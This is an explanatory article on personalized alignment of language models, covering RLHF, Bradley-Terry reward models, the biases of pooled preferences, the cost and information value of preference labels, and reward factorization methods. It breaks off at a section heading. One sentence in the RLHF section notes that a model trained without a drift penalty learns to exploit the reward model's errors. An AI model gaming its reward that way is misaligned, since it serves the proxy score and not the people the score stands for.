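# The cost of preference data and the difficulty of evaluation in personalized AI alignment

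## What personalized alignment is and what data it needs

Personalized alignment adapts a language model's behaviour to one person's preferences and values, within limits that hold for all users. It extends ordinary alignment, in which developers train a model to give the answers that people in general prefer. Both usually rely on comparison data, which is collected by having somebody read two or more answers to the same prompt and pick the best one. Personalized alignment needs this data from, or at least about, each person the model will serve.

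### From comparisons to a trained model

The usual way to train on such choices is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, used it to turn OpenAI's GPT-3 into InstructGPT, a model that follows instructions. They hired about 40 contractors as labellers, who first wrote example answers for GPT-3 to imitate. For each of about 33,000 prompts, a labeller then ranked between four and nine candidate answers. Each ranking of four answers produced six pairwise comparisons, and each ranking of nine produced 36.

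The team used these to train a second network, the reward model, which takes a prompt and an answer and returns one number, higher for answers that the labellers tended to prefer. In the last step, the language model answered more prompts, the reward model scored the answers, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusted the language model to raise the scores. This step needed no new human labels. The training included a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model, which was needed because without it the language model learns to exploit the reward model's errors.

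Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* explains that developers ask people to choose between answers because nobody can write human preferences down as a formula for a computer to optimize. People also find it much easier to tell a good answer from a bad one than to produce a good one. The label records only which of the two answers the person liked better, so both may be wrong or both excellent.

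The link between scores and choices is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. For a prompt x and two answers A and B, with scores r(x, A) and r(x, B), it reads:

P(A preferred to B) = exp(r(x, A)) / [exp(r(x, A)) + exp(r(x, B))] = 1 / [1 + exp(−d)], where d = r(x, A) − r(x, B)

Suppose the prompt is "Please suggest a drink", an example from *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2024), and the two answers are coffee and tea. If coffee scores 2 and tea scores 1, the difference d is 1 and the predicted chance that a person picks coffee is 1 / (1 + 0.37), or 73%. A difference of 2 would give 88%, and a difference of 0 would give 50%. Scores of 12 and 11 would also give 73%, because the prediction depends only on the difference.

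Training adjusts the scores so that the predictions fit the recorded choices. The loss for each label is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model assigned to the person's choice. In the example, the loss is 0.31 if the person picks coffee and 1.31 if the person picks tea, so a surprising choice shifts the scores more than an expected one. Some newer methods, such as direct preference optimization, skip the separate reward model and fit the language model directly to the comparisons. The fitted model still has an implicit score, and *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) gives the formula for it. Pooled labels therefore raise the same problem in these methods.

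### What pooling does

Suppose that 60% of people always want coffee, 40% always want tea, and the labels don't record who gave them. Each coffee label raises d in proportion to 1 − P, where P is the predicted chance of coffee, and each tea label lowers d in proportion to P. These effects cancel when 0.6 × (1 − P) = 0.4 × P, so P settles at 0.6 and d at 0.41. The reward model reproduces the split exactly, so it has made no error.

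A language model that then maximizes the expected score will suggest coffee every time, even to the tea drinkers, because coffee scores 0.41 more. Xiao and colleagues prove the general result, and in their own example pure maximization serves only the majority even when the split is 51% to 49%.

The penalty for drifting from the starting model softens this, but arbitrarily. The best policy now gives each answer a probability proportional to its starting probability times exp(r/β), where β is the strength of the penalty. If the starting model was evenly split, the trained model suggests coffee 60% of the time at β = 1 and 98% of the time at β = 0.1. If the starting model instead favoured tea nine times in ten, the trained model suggests coffee only 14% of the time at β = 1, even though the majority prefers coffee. Xiao and colleagues therefore replace the penalty with one that makes the model's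 answers match the proportions in the reward model. This cut the mismatch by 29% and 41% on two small language models.

Matching the proportions of preferences in a population is sensible for questions about that population, such as which dish a restaurant chain should add to its menu, but it does little for individual users. If 60% of users prefer coffee and 40% prefer tea, a model that suggests coffee to a random 60% and tea to the rest pleases 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 52% of them. Always suggesting coffee would please 60%, and doing better than that requires information about individual users.

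*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) treats the labeller's identity as one case of "hidden context", meaning something that affects the label but that the reward model never receives as input. The paper proves that pooled training then ranks answers by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each answer by how often it beats the others on average. This rule ignores how much each voter cares. The paper's example is a college admissions assistant whose users mostly come from richer families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. Suppose 80% of users gain 1 unit each from seeing something else, and 20% gain 10 units each from seeing the grant. Mentioning the grant gives a higher average gain (2 units versus 0.8), but the pooled comparisons favour leaving it out.

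How much harm pooling preferences does in practice depends on how much people disagree. InstructGPT's labellers agreed about 73% of the time. When Ouyang and colleagues split them into five groups, trained reward models on four and tested them on the fifth, accuracy was 69.6%, compared with 72.4% for labellers whose data had been used in training. Most of what the reward models learned therefore applied to other people, but the team had chosen its labellers partly for their agreement with the researchers, and the public is probably more varied. *When Personalization Meets Reality* (Dong, Hu et al., 2025) examined five annotators who had compared summaries of Reddit posts. At least one annotator dissented on 49% of the pairs, but the majority's choice still matched each annotator's own between 81% and 87% of the time. On a task like that, a personal model can add fairly little to a shared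 one, and some of the remaining disagreement comes from people being inconsistent with themselves.

### A score that depends on the person

The remedy is to make the score depend on the user. The score r(x, y) of an answer y becomes r(x, y, u) for user u, and the same Bradley-Terry formula applies to each person separately. If coffee leads by 2 for one user and trails by 2 for another, the predicted chances of choosing it are 88% and 12%, instead of averaging out to indifference. *A Survey on Personalized and Pluralistic Preference Alignment in Large Language Models* (Xie, Wu and colleagues, 2025) defines the goal as a separate policy for each user that maximizes that user's expected score. In practice, the policies can share nearly all their parameters, or be one model with different information about the user in its prompt.

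The data are harder to obtain than the formula. Each entry in a pooled dataset consists of a prompt, a preferred answer and a rejected one. A personal dataset must also record who chose, and Dong and colleagues point out that the usual practice of settling disagreements by majority vote discards this information. Recording who chose is not enough if no two people judged the same pair. Most of the InstructGPT comparisons were labelled by only one contractor each because of cost, which makes it difficult to distinguish differences between labellers from differences between prompts.

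Personalized alignment also needs enough labels from each person. InstructGPT's 33,000 ranked prompts come to roughly 800 per labeller, and those labellers were paid. Ordinary users don't do this kind of labelling, and Xie and colleagues note that one person's interactions with a system are often too few for meaningful learning. A developer who runs short of pooled labels can hire more labellers, but only u can supply labels that reflect u's own preferences.

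Existing models are in a sense already personalized, but to a few crowdworkers rather than to their users. *Personalisation within bounds* (Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues, 2023) cites one dataset in which five contractors supplied half the labels and another in which about 20 workers supplied 80%. The paper uses the term "implicit personalization" for the way a model takes on these workers' tastes, as filtered through the developer's instructions.

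### What a system can know about a person

Comparisons are not the only evidence about u. *A Survey on Personalized Alignment* (Guan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) divides the evidence into explicit preferences, which a person states, and implicit preferences, which a system infers from the person's writing, demographics, or behaviour such as clicks, ratings and choices between answers. A comparison is implicit evidence under this division. It shows which answer the person chose but not why.

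Explicit preferences are convenient because a user's score for an answer can be calculated directly from them. Guan and colleagues represent these preferences as a list of stances between −1 and 1, one for each dimension on which answers can differ. Each answer is also rated on those dimensions, and its personal score is the sum of stance times rating. Suppose the prompt asks about blockchain and the dimensions are technical detail and practical use. An answer about cryptographic hashing might rate 0.9 on technical detail and 0.2 on practical use, and an answer that likens blockchain to a shared notebook 0.2 and 0.8. For a manager with stances of −0.3 and 0.9, the hashing answer scores −0.09 and the notebook answer 0.66. For an engineer with stances of 0.8 and 0.1, the hashing answer scores higher, at 0.74 to 0.24. The ratings do not depend on the user, so anyone can supply them, and only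 the stances need to come from the user.

People seldom state such stances, as they may be unwilling to, unable to put them into words, or unaware of them. Implicit evidence is more plentiful but noisy, repetitive and sometimes contradictory, so many systems try to infer explicit preferences from it. In an example from Guan and colleagues, a business consultant complains that an explanation of quantum computing is too theoretical, then chooses answers about Japan and public speaking that give practical tips rather than history. The system infers a general preference for practical answers and applies it to blockchain. The inference is plausible, but it assumes that the preference carries over from travel to technology. Guan and colleagues concede that stances can change with context, and that most studies treat them as fixed because context-dependent stances are hard to implement.

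Preferences can also be divided by what they are about. Kirk and colleagues separate preferences in communication style, such as length, formality and technicality, from a person's values or ideology, and both from the information a model retains about the user. The consultant's preference for practical tips is about style. Deciding whether to take a distant job or stay near an ageing parent involves values, and a short, friendly and practical reply could still weigh the job against the parent in a way the user would reject.

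*Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles* (Poole and Jahanbakhsh, 2026) argues that values are a better basis for advice than personas, demographics or style, because values are stable across situations and the others capture only fragments of a person. It uses a 57-item questionnaire from psychology. Each item describes a person, and respondents rate from 1 to 6 how similar that person is to them. The answers yield scores on 19 values, measured against the respondent's own average. In a sample of 10,000 opening requests to chatbots, 25% of those that sought personal advice contained a conflict between values.

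This approach is attractive because it needs little data: 57 answers given once can help personalize responses to questions that nobody has asked yet. But none of the 57 is a judgement on anything a model wrote. It is an assumption that a person who ranks security highly will prefer the answer that stresses security, and Poole and Jahanbakhsh do not set out to test it. They aim to make the model's answers reflect the user's profile, and explicitly do not try to predict what the user would choose.

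### Limits for everyone, preferences within them

All serious proposals limit what the user can decide. Guan and colleagues, for example, propose a two-layer objective. Universal values, which they take to be helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, take priority and limit which answers are acceptable. Within those limits, the system follows the user's own preferences. Ethical principles determine the weights on the universal values, and the user's feedback determines the trade-offs among personal preferences.

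Kirk and colleagues had already proposed such bounds in 2023, and were more definite about who sets them. In their proposal, national or international rules bind every model, the provider may add restrictions, and the user chooses among what remains. Guan and colleagues leave the question more open, and one of their examples shows why it matters. When asked what happens after death, the model describes brain activity and organ function to one user and assures another that faith in Christ leads to eternal life. Guan and colleagues present both replies as personal variations within the bounds of honesty. Some readers would accept the second as an answer in the user's own terms, while others would say that the model has asserted something it has no grounds to assert.

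The layers also need different data. Labels from any competent person can help train and test the outer layer, because its limits are the same for every user. The inner layer needs data about the particular user, and Guan and colleagues find two gaps here. First, good personal data are limited in quantity, variety and time span, and there may be none for a new user, which is known as the cold start problem. Second, there is no unified framework for evaluating whether a model both respects universal values and satisfies the individual. Xie and colleagues likewise found no evaluation method or benchmark accepted across the field.

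The gaps are connected because the most reliable way to learn whether a model serves u is to ask u, and every comparison held out for testing is one fewer for training. The two remaining questions are how little a system can ask of a person and still learn what they want, and what evidence from the same few minutes of that person's time would show that it has succeeded.

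## What a preference label costs and how much it reveals

A preference label takes someone's time, usually costs money, and gives a system some information about that person. Published datasets allow a fair estimate of the price, and the Bradley-Terry model can be used to calculate the amount of information. That amount varies far more than the price because it depends on how much the candidate answers differ.

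### What researchers have paid

The best-documented personal dataset is PRISM. For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,500 people in late 2023 through Prolific, a website where people take part in research for pay. Participants first filled in a survey about their background, their values and how they wanted AI to behave. The team then asked each of them to have six conversations with language models: two on any topic, two on something important to them, and two on something controversial where they lived.

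The participant wrote the opening prompt, and up to four models from a pool of 21 answered it. The participant rated each answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", which the software stored as a hidden score from 1 to 100. The highest-scoring model then continued the conversation, giving two answers at every turn, and the participant scored both.

The 1,500 participants were paid £9 an hour for a task that took 70 minutes on average, which comes to £10.50 each and £15,750 in total. They produced 8,011 conversations containing 68,371 scored answers, so a conversation cost £1.97 and a scored answer 23p, before Prolific's fees. These figures may be slightly too high, because only 1,396 people (93%) went on from the survey to the conversations, and the consent form ruled out pay for an unfinished stage. If only those 1,396 earned the full £10.50, a scored answer cost 21p plus a share of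 what the other 104 earned for the survey. Both estimates cover the time participants spent on the survey, writing prompts and giving feedback at the end, but not the cost of building the website, ethics review or the researchers' own time.

The size of most pooled datasets is given in pairs rather than scored answers. Four scored answers yield six pairs and two yield one, so PRISM contains at most about 67,000 pairs, and the price per pair is also about 23p (roughly 29 US cents at the time).

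A pooled dataset costs much the same per label. Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) estimate in *Skywork-Reward-V2* that each human-labelled pair for their reward models cost $0.10 to $0.70. Fewer than 20 trained annotators spent between ten seconds and five minutes on each pair and produced 2,000 to 3,000 labels a week over about nine months. Several of the paper's authors labelled pairs without pay. For planning, Liu, Zeng and colleagues assume 50 cents for a human label and 5 cents for a label from a language model that has seen similar human-labelled examples. At those prices, $50,000 buys 100,000 human labels, or 50,000 human labels and 500,000 from models.

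*PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026) brought back 530 of the PRISM participants in 2025 and paid them £12 an hour for 52 minutes on average, or £10.40 each. The participants held 8,473 conversations and gave 67,821 judgements, which works out at 8p a judgement. The cost fell from 23p mostly because each answer counts as a judgement, and participants answered several questions about the same conversations, such as how much they liked each one and how engaging it was. *CommunityBench* (2026), which tests how well models fit the norms of online communities, reports paying about $15 an hour.

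The highest rates come from Meta. For *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2026) hired annotators through a data-labelling company at $28 to $90 an hour, depending on country and education, or about 47 cents to $1.50 a minute. PRISM's participants took about 3.6 minutes per set of answers, including time spent on the survey, so a comparison at Meta's rates could easily cost more than a dollar. The 50 cents assumed in the calculations below is therefore moderate.

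### Why personal labels are dearer

A personal label costs about as much to collect as a pooled one, but it serves far fewer people. At $0.50 per label, 100,000 pooled labels cost $50,000 and can train a reward model that every user shares. Collecting 100 labels from each of a million users would cost $50 million at the same price. Even if the users were unpaid, at one minute per label they would spend about 1.7 million hours in total.

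One annotator cannot replace another when the label records a personal preference. In *CommunityBench*, by contrast, three annotators judge each pair of answers against a written profile of the community and are told to set aside their own bias, so any careful reader could replace one of them. Skywork's annotators could also look up facts, ask a language model to run code, and consult other models before deciding, but these aids don't help someone label their own preference.

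Pooled labels are also easier to clean. Liu and colleagues labelled objective and uncontroversial pairs first, and discarded pairs when the annotator could not tell which answer was better. For one experimental model, they also reversed labels that conflicted with the rest of their evidence. They found that mixing pairs with opposite preferences led reward models to rely on irrelevant cues such as formatting. Cleaning labels this way makes sense if disagreement is noise, but in a personal dataset, a label that contradicts the majority may be what the system needs to learn, and other people's labels cannot show that it is a mistake.

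The remaining checks test whether annotators are paying attention. During training, Zhang and colleagues mixed in tasks where only one of the four answers was relevant to the prompt. The others might be a recipe or a note about a Mediterranean cruise. Auditors also read the annotators' written reasons for their choices, and the team removed more than 350 annotators who repeatedly failed the checks. These checks catch people who don't read the answers, but they can't show whether people who do read them report their preferences accurately. When an annotator is removed from a pooled dataset, others can replace the lost labels, but in a personal dataset they can't replace the record of that person's preferences.

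Personal labelling is also slow because people have to judge matters from their own lives. PRISM's participants wrote their own prompts, many of them about their work, religion or relationships. This makes the labels more realistic, but it tires participants, and the team could not prepare the prompts or answers in advance. The team told the models to keep answers under 50 words, partly to limit fatigue, but the answers averaged 89. It asked participants to vary the length of their conversations from two turns to ten, and many stopped after the second. Age also mattered in Meta's project, where annotators over 55 had so much trouble with the software that they needed help by video call, and they often submitted work late or incomplete.

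Preferences can also change, which means paying for new labels. In PRISM-X, Kirk and colleagues showed returning participants the instructions for AI behaviour they had written two years earlier, and 92% agreed that the text still reflected their preferences. Nearly half edited it, but the edits were small on average. Only requests for personalized guidance became significantly more common, rising from 42% of participants to 50%. General principles therefore seem to last for a couple of years. This was a weak test, though, because approving an old statement is easier than writing the same one again. People can also keep their principles while changing their minds about particular answers.

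A developer could avoid some of these costs by inferring preferences from what users already do, but the returning participants were less comfortable with that. On a scale from 0 to 100, they rated the acceptability of methods that rely on their explicit input, such as ratings and stated preferences, at 74 on average. They rated methods that infer preferences from things like chat history or demographics at 52 on average.

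### Why the data are hard to share

Sharing a personal dataset would spread its cost over many research groups, but privacy concerns make sharing difficult. Li, Guan and colleagues (2025), in *From 1,000,000 Users to Every User*, list privacy among the main obstacles to collecting personal preference data, along with the time required and the number of samples needed from each user.

The conversations in PRISM cover abortion, religion, immigration, disputes at work and intimate relationships, and each is linked to a profile with details such as the participant's age, ethnicity and country. Kirk and colleagues replaced names with numeric IDs, searched the texts for identifying details and obtained consent to publication. Participants had 14 days to withdraw their data. For later requests, the team promised to delete entries within 30 days of verifying the person's identity. The terms of use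 forbid attempts to identify anyone. The team still acknowledges a risk of re-identification, and no precaution can remove it entirely, because the link between a person's profile and their choices makes the data useful for personalization.

Pooled datasets face less of this trade-off because a pooled reward model relies little on personal details. When Liu and colleagues removed such details from pairs in the Skywork data, or replaced them with neutral placeholders, their reward models still picked the right answer almost every time.

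Li and colleagues worked around the problem by building AlignX, a dataset of 1.3 million examples drawn mostly from public Reddit posts. Since the posts were anonymous, the "users" are composites. For each example, a program searched the collection for posts or choices that pointed to similar preferences and presented them as one person's history. This method produces more data than a survey could, but nobody can ask these composite users whether an answer suits them.

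### What one comparison reveals

Suppose that a person gives weight w to one trait, such as technical detail, and that two answers A and B differ by d on that trait and are otherwise equal. The difference in their scores is then w × d, and the Bradley-Terry model gives the chance s that the person picks A:

s = 1 / [1 + exp(−wd)]

Let y be 1 if the person picks A and 0 if the person picks B. The log-likelihood of the choice, which is the training loss from the previous section with its sign reversed, is

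y ln(s) + (1 − y) ln(1 − s)

Its slope with respect to w is (y − s)d. The steeper this slope tends to be, the more a choice narrows down w. Statisticians therefore define the Fisher information as the average of the squared slope. The average of (y − s)² is s(1 − s), so

I(w) = s(1 − s)d²

The factor s(1 − s) reaches its maximum of 1/4 when the person is equally likely to pick either answer, so for a given d, a comparison supplies at most d²/4.

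Information from independent comparisons adds up, so after n comparisons that each provide information I, the standard error of the estimated weight is about 1/√(nI). A standard error of 0.3 requires total information of 1/0.3², or about 11.1. The table shows how many comparisons this takes in the best case and what they cost at 50 cents each.

| Difference between the answers (d) | Information per comparison, at most | Comparisons needed | Cost |
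|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 45 | $22.50 |
| 0.5 | 0.0625 | 178 | $89 |
| 0.2 | 0.01 | about 1,100 | about $555 |

Answers that are five times closer together require 25 times as many labels. Even at the lowest of these prices, the labels give only a rough estimate of a single weight, enough to tell which way the person leans but not how strongly. If the true weight is 1, an estimate with a standard error of 0.3 will usually fall between 0.4 and 1.6. A person with a weight of 0.4 would pick the more technical of two answers one unit apart 60% of the time, and a person with a weight of 1.6 would pick it 83% of the time.

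The table assumes a person close to indifference. Someone with a weight of 2 chooses more predictably, so each choice reveals less about the weight, and measuring it equally precisely at d = 1 takes 106 comparisons rather than 45. The most informative pairs of answers differ clearly but still leave some doubt about the choice. For a weight of 1, the best difference is about 2.4, where the person picks the favoured answer 92% of the time and 26 comparisons are enough. At a difference of 6, the choice is almost certain, and the number of comparisons needed rises to about 125.

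Offering more answers at once has a limited benefit. Under the usual extension of the Bradley-Terry model, the information from picking the best of several answers equals the variance of the trait across those answers, weighted by each answer's chance of being picked. This variance is at most a quarter of the squared gap between the two most extreme answers. For a single trait, a choice among four answers therefore has the same maximum information as a choice between the two most extreme of them. A larger set still helps because it is more likely to contain answers that are far apart on the trait, and because its answers can vary on several traits.

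When there are several traits, the labels also have to distinguish their effects. If the longer answer is always the more technical one, the labels can't show whether the person likes length or technical detail, however many there are. AlignX describes preferences along 90 dimensions. A system that learned all 90 weights from one person's comparisons alone would need at least 90 pairs, each differing in a new way, to determine the weights, and more to estimate them precisely. The methods in the next section need fewer labels because they use information from other people or more carefully chosen questions.

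A typical PRISM participant judged about 19 sets of answers. If we treat these as 19 choices with a gap of 1, the same calculation gives a standard error of at least 0.46 on one weight. The scores contain more information than the choices because they also show how much better one answer was, but sliders add noise. More than half of the scored answers also come from later turns, where the same model wrote both answers. Kirk and colleagues found that these answers were more alike in style and content than the opening ones and received closer scores, so they probably reveal less, though they take just as long to read.

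In PRISM-X, Kirk and colleagues trained one copy of a small Llama model (Meta's open-weight series) on all participants' pooled PRISM labels, and another that also learned a separate representation of each participant. The participants returned to compare these two models with two others, without knowing which was which. They preferred the personalized model's first answer in 31.8% of trials and the pooled model's in 28.5%, where chance would be 25%. After full conversations, they rated the personalized model 1.5 points out of 100 higher than the pooled one. The gap may be small because the labels held little information about each person, or because most participants wanted similar things.

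### Candidate answers that are too alike

The difference d depends on the answers people see, which usually come from language models. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a user who writes "I'm struggling with a loss." Some people would like a reply that draws on their faith, and others a secular one. If the model offers four secular replies, people's choices among them cannot reveal this preference, however many labels they give.

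To find out how common this is, the team compared what people choose with what models write. The polling company YouGov recruited 3,000 people in each of five countries (the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India) to match the national population on characteristics such as age, gender and education. Each participant saw 20 everyday prompts from a pool of 60, on subjects such as travel, writing and personal advice. Every prompt came with four short answers. One was Llama 3.3's default answer, and the team had selected the other three to represent two opposite values and a balance between them.

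Most of the prompts used two dimensions from the World Values Survey, a long-running international study. The first runs from traditional values, such as religion, family and deference to authority, to secular-rational ones. The second runs from survival values, which stress economic and physical security, to self-expression values, such as individual autonomy and tolerance. The team scored each choice 0, 0.5 or 1 on the relevant dimension and averaged each person's scores. In all five countries the averages centred on the balanced position, though many people leaned in each direction.

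The team then gave the same prompts to 21 language models and used an LLM judge (a language model that compares answers in place of a person) to place their answers on the two dimensions. In English, nearly all the answers were on the secular-rational and self-expression side. The pattern was similar but looser in French, Italian and Portuguese, while in Hindi some models moved towards traditional and survival values. The models' range in English covered 41% of human preferences, meaning that 41% of people scored at least as high as the lowest model score on each dimension. This measures overlap in values, so the other 59% did not necessarily dislike the answers.

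Many people liked the default answer, which was one of four options. They picked it 61% of the time in the United States and between 35% and 53% of the time elsewhere. The main analysis leaves these choices out because, as Zhang and colleagues explain, the default usually expressed secular-rational or self-expression values, so including it gave those values two of the four options. With the default choices included, people's scores shift towards self-expression, but many remain on the survival side and the spread between traditional and secular-rational values stays balanced. The survey is therefore good evidence that people's values differ more than the models' answers do, but weaker evidence that the models serve most people badly.

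Collecting useful preference data requires sets of candidate answers that contain the alternatives. Developers usually generate candidates by temperature sampling, which means running a model several times with some randomness in its choice of words. Averaged across the 21 models, a set of four such answers contained at least one traditional answer only 15% of the time and at least one survival answer 30% of the time. Increasing the randomness did not reliably help, because different words can express the same values.

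Zhang and colleagues propose negatively correlated sampling, in which including one kind of answer in a set makes similar answers less likely to appear in it. They ask one model to write four answers together that "represent diverse values", but they don't name any particular values. Coverage rose to 60% for traditional values and 53% for survival values.

Including a traditional answer in more sets could reduce the cost of learning the weight on the traditional dimension. For a rough calculation, suppose that the answers in a set differ by 1 on this dimension when one of them is traditional, and by 0.2 otherwise. If 15% of sets contain a traditional answer, the average information per choice is at most 0.15 × 0.25 + 0.85 × 0.01, or about 0.046, and estimating the weight with a standard error of 0.3 takes about 240 choices. At 60%, the maximum is 0.154, and about 72 choices are enough. At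 50 cents a label, the cost falls from about $120 to $36, with no change in what annotators earn per label or how carefully they read.

The team's training experiments support the same conclusion. The team prepared three sets of candidate answers to PRISM's opening prompts: temperature samples from one Llama model, PRISM's original answers from 21 models, and negatively correlated samples from the same Llama model. An LLM judge then simulated a person who always favoured one of the four values. The team trained models on the judge's choices and had the same judge compare their answers with those of the untrained model. If training has no effect, the trained model wins about 50% of the time.

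For traditional values, a small Llama model trained with direct preference optimization won 49% of the time with temperature samples from one model, 56% with PRISM's original answers, which came from 21 models, and 81% with negatively correlated samples, which came from asking one model for varied answers. For survival values, the figures were 51%, 62% and 81%. Asking one model for variety thus helped far more than drawing answers from 21 models. The same judge gave the labels and marked the results, so its errors matter little to this comparison, and the failure with temperature samples came from the candidate answers.

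The improvement did not appear in every test. When the small model received ten of the judge's choices in its prompt instead of being trained, it won 43% of the time for survival values with negatively correlated samples, compared with 49% for PRISM's original answers. Zhang and colleagues also concede that their positive result is weaker than their negative one, because they measured it only on these two dimensions. Asking for diverse values may do little to vary tone or length, which also matter to users. Answers written to contrast with one another may also differ from those a model normally gives, so a preference learned from them could matter less in ordinary use.

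### The Community Alignment dataset

Meta used negatively correlated sampling to collect a public dataset, Community Alignment, in two waves during 2025. It contains 233,319 comparisons from 3,603 annotators in the same five countries, and 66% of them are in languages other than English. Annotators were instructed to rely only on their own opinion and chose the best of four answers at each turn, in conversations of two to four turns. In the first turn, three of the answers were negatively correlated samples and the fourth was Llama's default. In later turns, all four were negatively correlated samples.

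The main advance for personalization is that each person provides more data. The median annotator completed 26 conversations and 67 comparisons, compared with 6 and 19 in PRISM. By the earlier formula, 67 choices with a gap of 1 would give a standard error of at best 0.24 on one weight, about half of PRISM's 0.46. Annotators also explained 44% of their choices in writing, which can show why they preferred an answer.

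At least ten people judged each of 2,582 prompts. This overlap lets researchers separate differences between people from differences between prompts, which most of the InstructGPT labels do not allow. The team created the overlap by writing some prompts in advance, and annotators supplied the rest.

The dataset is large but not fully representative. Even annotators who worked in Hindi or Italian needed some English, because the instructions were in English and the auditors had to read the explanations. In India, 69% of the annotators were men and 74% were aged 18 to 34. Zhang and colleagues therefore also provide a subset of 2,215 people balanced by age, gender and ethnicity, but they could not balance it by education. Every candidate answer came from the same Llama model, so the data cover only the range of answers that this model can produce when prompted.

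The dataset is also limited by its choice of subjects. The team used a language model to draft the shared prompts and told it to avoid politics, physical and mental health, and human rights, where people's values are likely to differ sharply. The dataset covers these topics mainly through prompts that annotators wrote themselves, and for those there is usually no second person's choice to compare.

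## Learning one person's preferences from few answers

The most direct way to personalize is to train a separate reward model on each person's comparisons alone. This takes many labels because a reward model has many weights. Even if developers train only the final layer of a pretrained model, that layer typically has thousands of weights, far more than one person's comparisons can determine. *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues, 2025) found that separate models needed about 25 times as many answers per person as a method that shares what it learns across people.

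### Sharing components across people

That method is reward factorization. A person's score for an answer is again a weighted sum, as with Guan and colleagues' stances and ratings, but the system learns the shared components from people's choices:

r_u(x, y) = w_u · φ(x, y) = w₁φ₁(x, y) + … + w_Kφ_K(x, y)

One network, φ, gives every answer K component scores, and each person u has K weights for those scores. The idea comes from recommender systems, which fill in a mostly empty table of people's film ratings by assuming that a few underlying patterns explain them all.

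Suppose three components measure brevity, technical detail and friendliness, and a user asks how vaccines work. Answer A is short and friendly, and scores (2, 0, 1) on these components. Answer B is long and technical, and scores (0, 3, 0). Ana's weights are (1, 0.2, 0.5) and Ben's are (0.2, 1, 0).

- Ana scores A at 1 × 2 + 0.5 × 1 = 2.5 and B at 0.2 × 3 = 0.6.
- Ben scores A at 0.2 × 2 = 0.4 and B at 1 × 3 = 3.

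Under the Bradley-Terry model, Ana picks A 87% of the time and Ben picks it 7% of the time.

Now suppose Ben is new and the system starts with all his weights at zero. He picks B. Each weight moves in proportion to (y − s) times the difference between the answers on that trait, and the differences are (2, −3, 1). With s at 0.5 and a step size of 0.2, his weights become (−0.2, 0.3, −0.1). All three move because the system cannot tell from one choice which trait mattered. The next two answers differ only in brevity, by 2, and Ben picks the shorter one. His brevity weight rises to about 0.04 and the others don't change. After two choices, the system already ranks B above A for him, though its weights are still far from his true ones. The system can often rank answers correctly if the proportions between the weights are roughly right, so a handful of labels can help even though measuring each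 weight precisely takes dozens.

Real systems refit a person's weights to all of their answers together. With the components frozen, this is ordinary logistic regression, which is quick and reliable. Learning the components is harder because they and the weights are both unknown and multiply each other. For example, doubling every component and halving every weight changes no prediction. Shenfeld and colleagues stabilize training by starting from a standard matrix factorization of the recorded choices and penalizing large weights. They found that with 40 labels per person, using more than six components improved accuracy little.

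The main tests used simulated users. In one dataset, language models played 84 users, each with two traits, such as a liking for short answers. An LLM judge preferred the personalized reply to the original model's 77% of the time after five answers from a new user, 83% after ten, and 85% after 20. The personal scores also predicted choices 10–15% better than a shared reward model when there were fewer than ten answers.

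Twenty-eight volunteers then each made 15 comparisons for training and 15 for testing. They preferred the personalized answers to GPT-4o's default answers 67% of the time (95% confidence interval: 57% to 77%). This is good evidence that the answers improved, but not that personalization was the cause. The volunteers never saw answers optimized for a shared reward model, so some of the gain may come from qualities that nearly everyone likes.

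In *LoRe*, Bose, Xiong and colleagues (2025) directly compared a similar method with a shared model. They trained the components on one group of people and fitted only the weights for another. On PersonalLLM, a dataset whose simulated users are mixtures of ten reward models, nine labels per new user raised accuracy from 86% to 93% when the users differed most. On Reddit summaries, with 20 real annotators in each group and 50 labels from each new annotator, accuracy rose from 60% to 66%. On PRISM, with 643 real people in each group and an average of fewer than four labels per new person, it rose from 61% to 71%.

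### Inferring the person in one step

Other methods train a network to infer a person's preferences from their labels, so nothing has to be fitted for a new user. Poddar, Wan and colleagues (2024), in *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning*, use an encoder that turns a few of a person's labelled pairs into a probability distribution over a hidden vector z. A reward model then scores each answer given z. Training rewards accurate predictions of the person's other choices and penalizes distributions that are far from a starting distribution shared by all users. A person with few or contradictory labels should therefore get a wider distribution.

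Poddar and colleagues also simulated their users. With two types of user, one preferring helpful answers and the other honest ones, two to eight labels raised accuracy from the shared model's 50% to 75%. With four types, accuracy rose from 53% to 61%. The shared model did so badly because the researchers had removed the pairs on which all users agreed. The results therefore show that the method can distinguish users with opposed preferences, but they overstate the gain in ordinary use. The method also tolerated some careless answers, since it still beat the shared model when a quarter of the user's labels were reversed.

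*Group Preference Optimization* (GPO; Zhao, Dang and Grover, 2023) takes a related approach called meta-learning, which trains a model to learn from few examples. It repeatedly splits one group's survey answers into two parts and trains a network to predict one part from the other. The trained network can then do the same for a new group without changing its parameters. GPO improved on the best alternative by an average of 7.1% for 22 US demographic groups and 8.4% for 14 countries, and it also did best for individuals. The answers came from real people, but they were choices among fixed survey options, which are much simpler than a chatbot's replies.

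*Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (Lee, Kweon and colleagues, 2026) combines an encoder with shared components. From each labelled pair, the encoder estimates the person's position in a preference space, along with a variance. The method then averages these estimates, giving more influence to the more certain ones. If one label suggests 0.2 with a variance of 1 and another suggests 0.8 with a variance of 4, the combined estimate is 0.32 with a variance of 0.8. The system sets the person's weights according to how close this estimate is to patterns common among the training users. For new users, accuracy rose from 90.5% to 95.1% on PersonalLLM, from 60.4% to 62.4% on Reddit summaries, and from 60.2% to 61.6% on PRISM.

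### Whether the gains hold up

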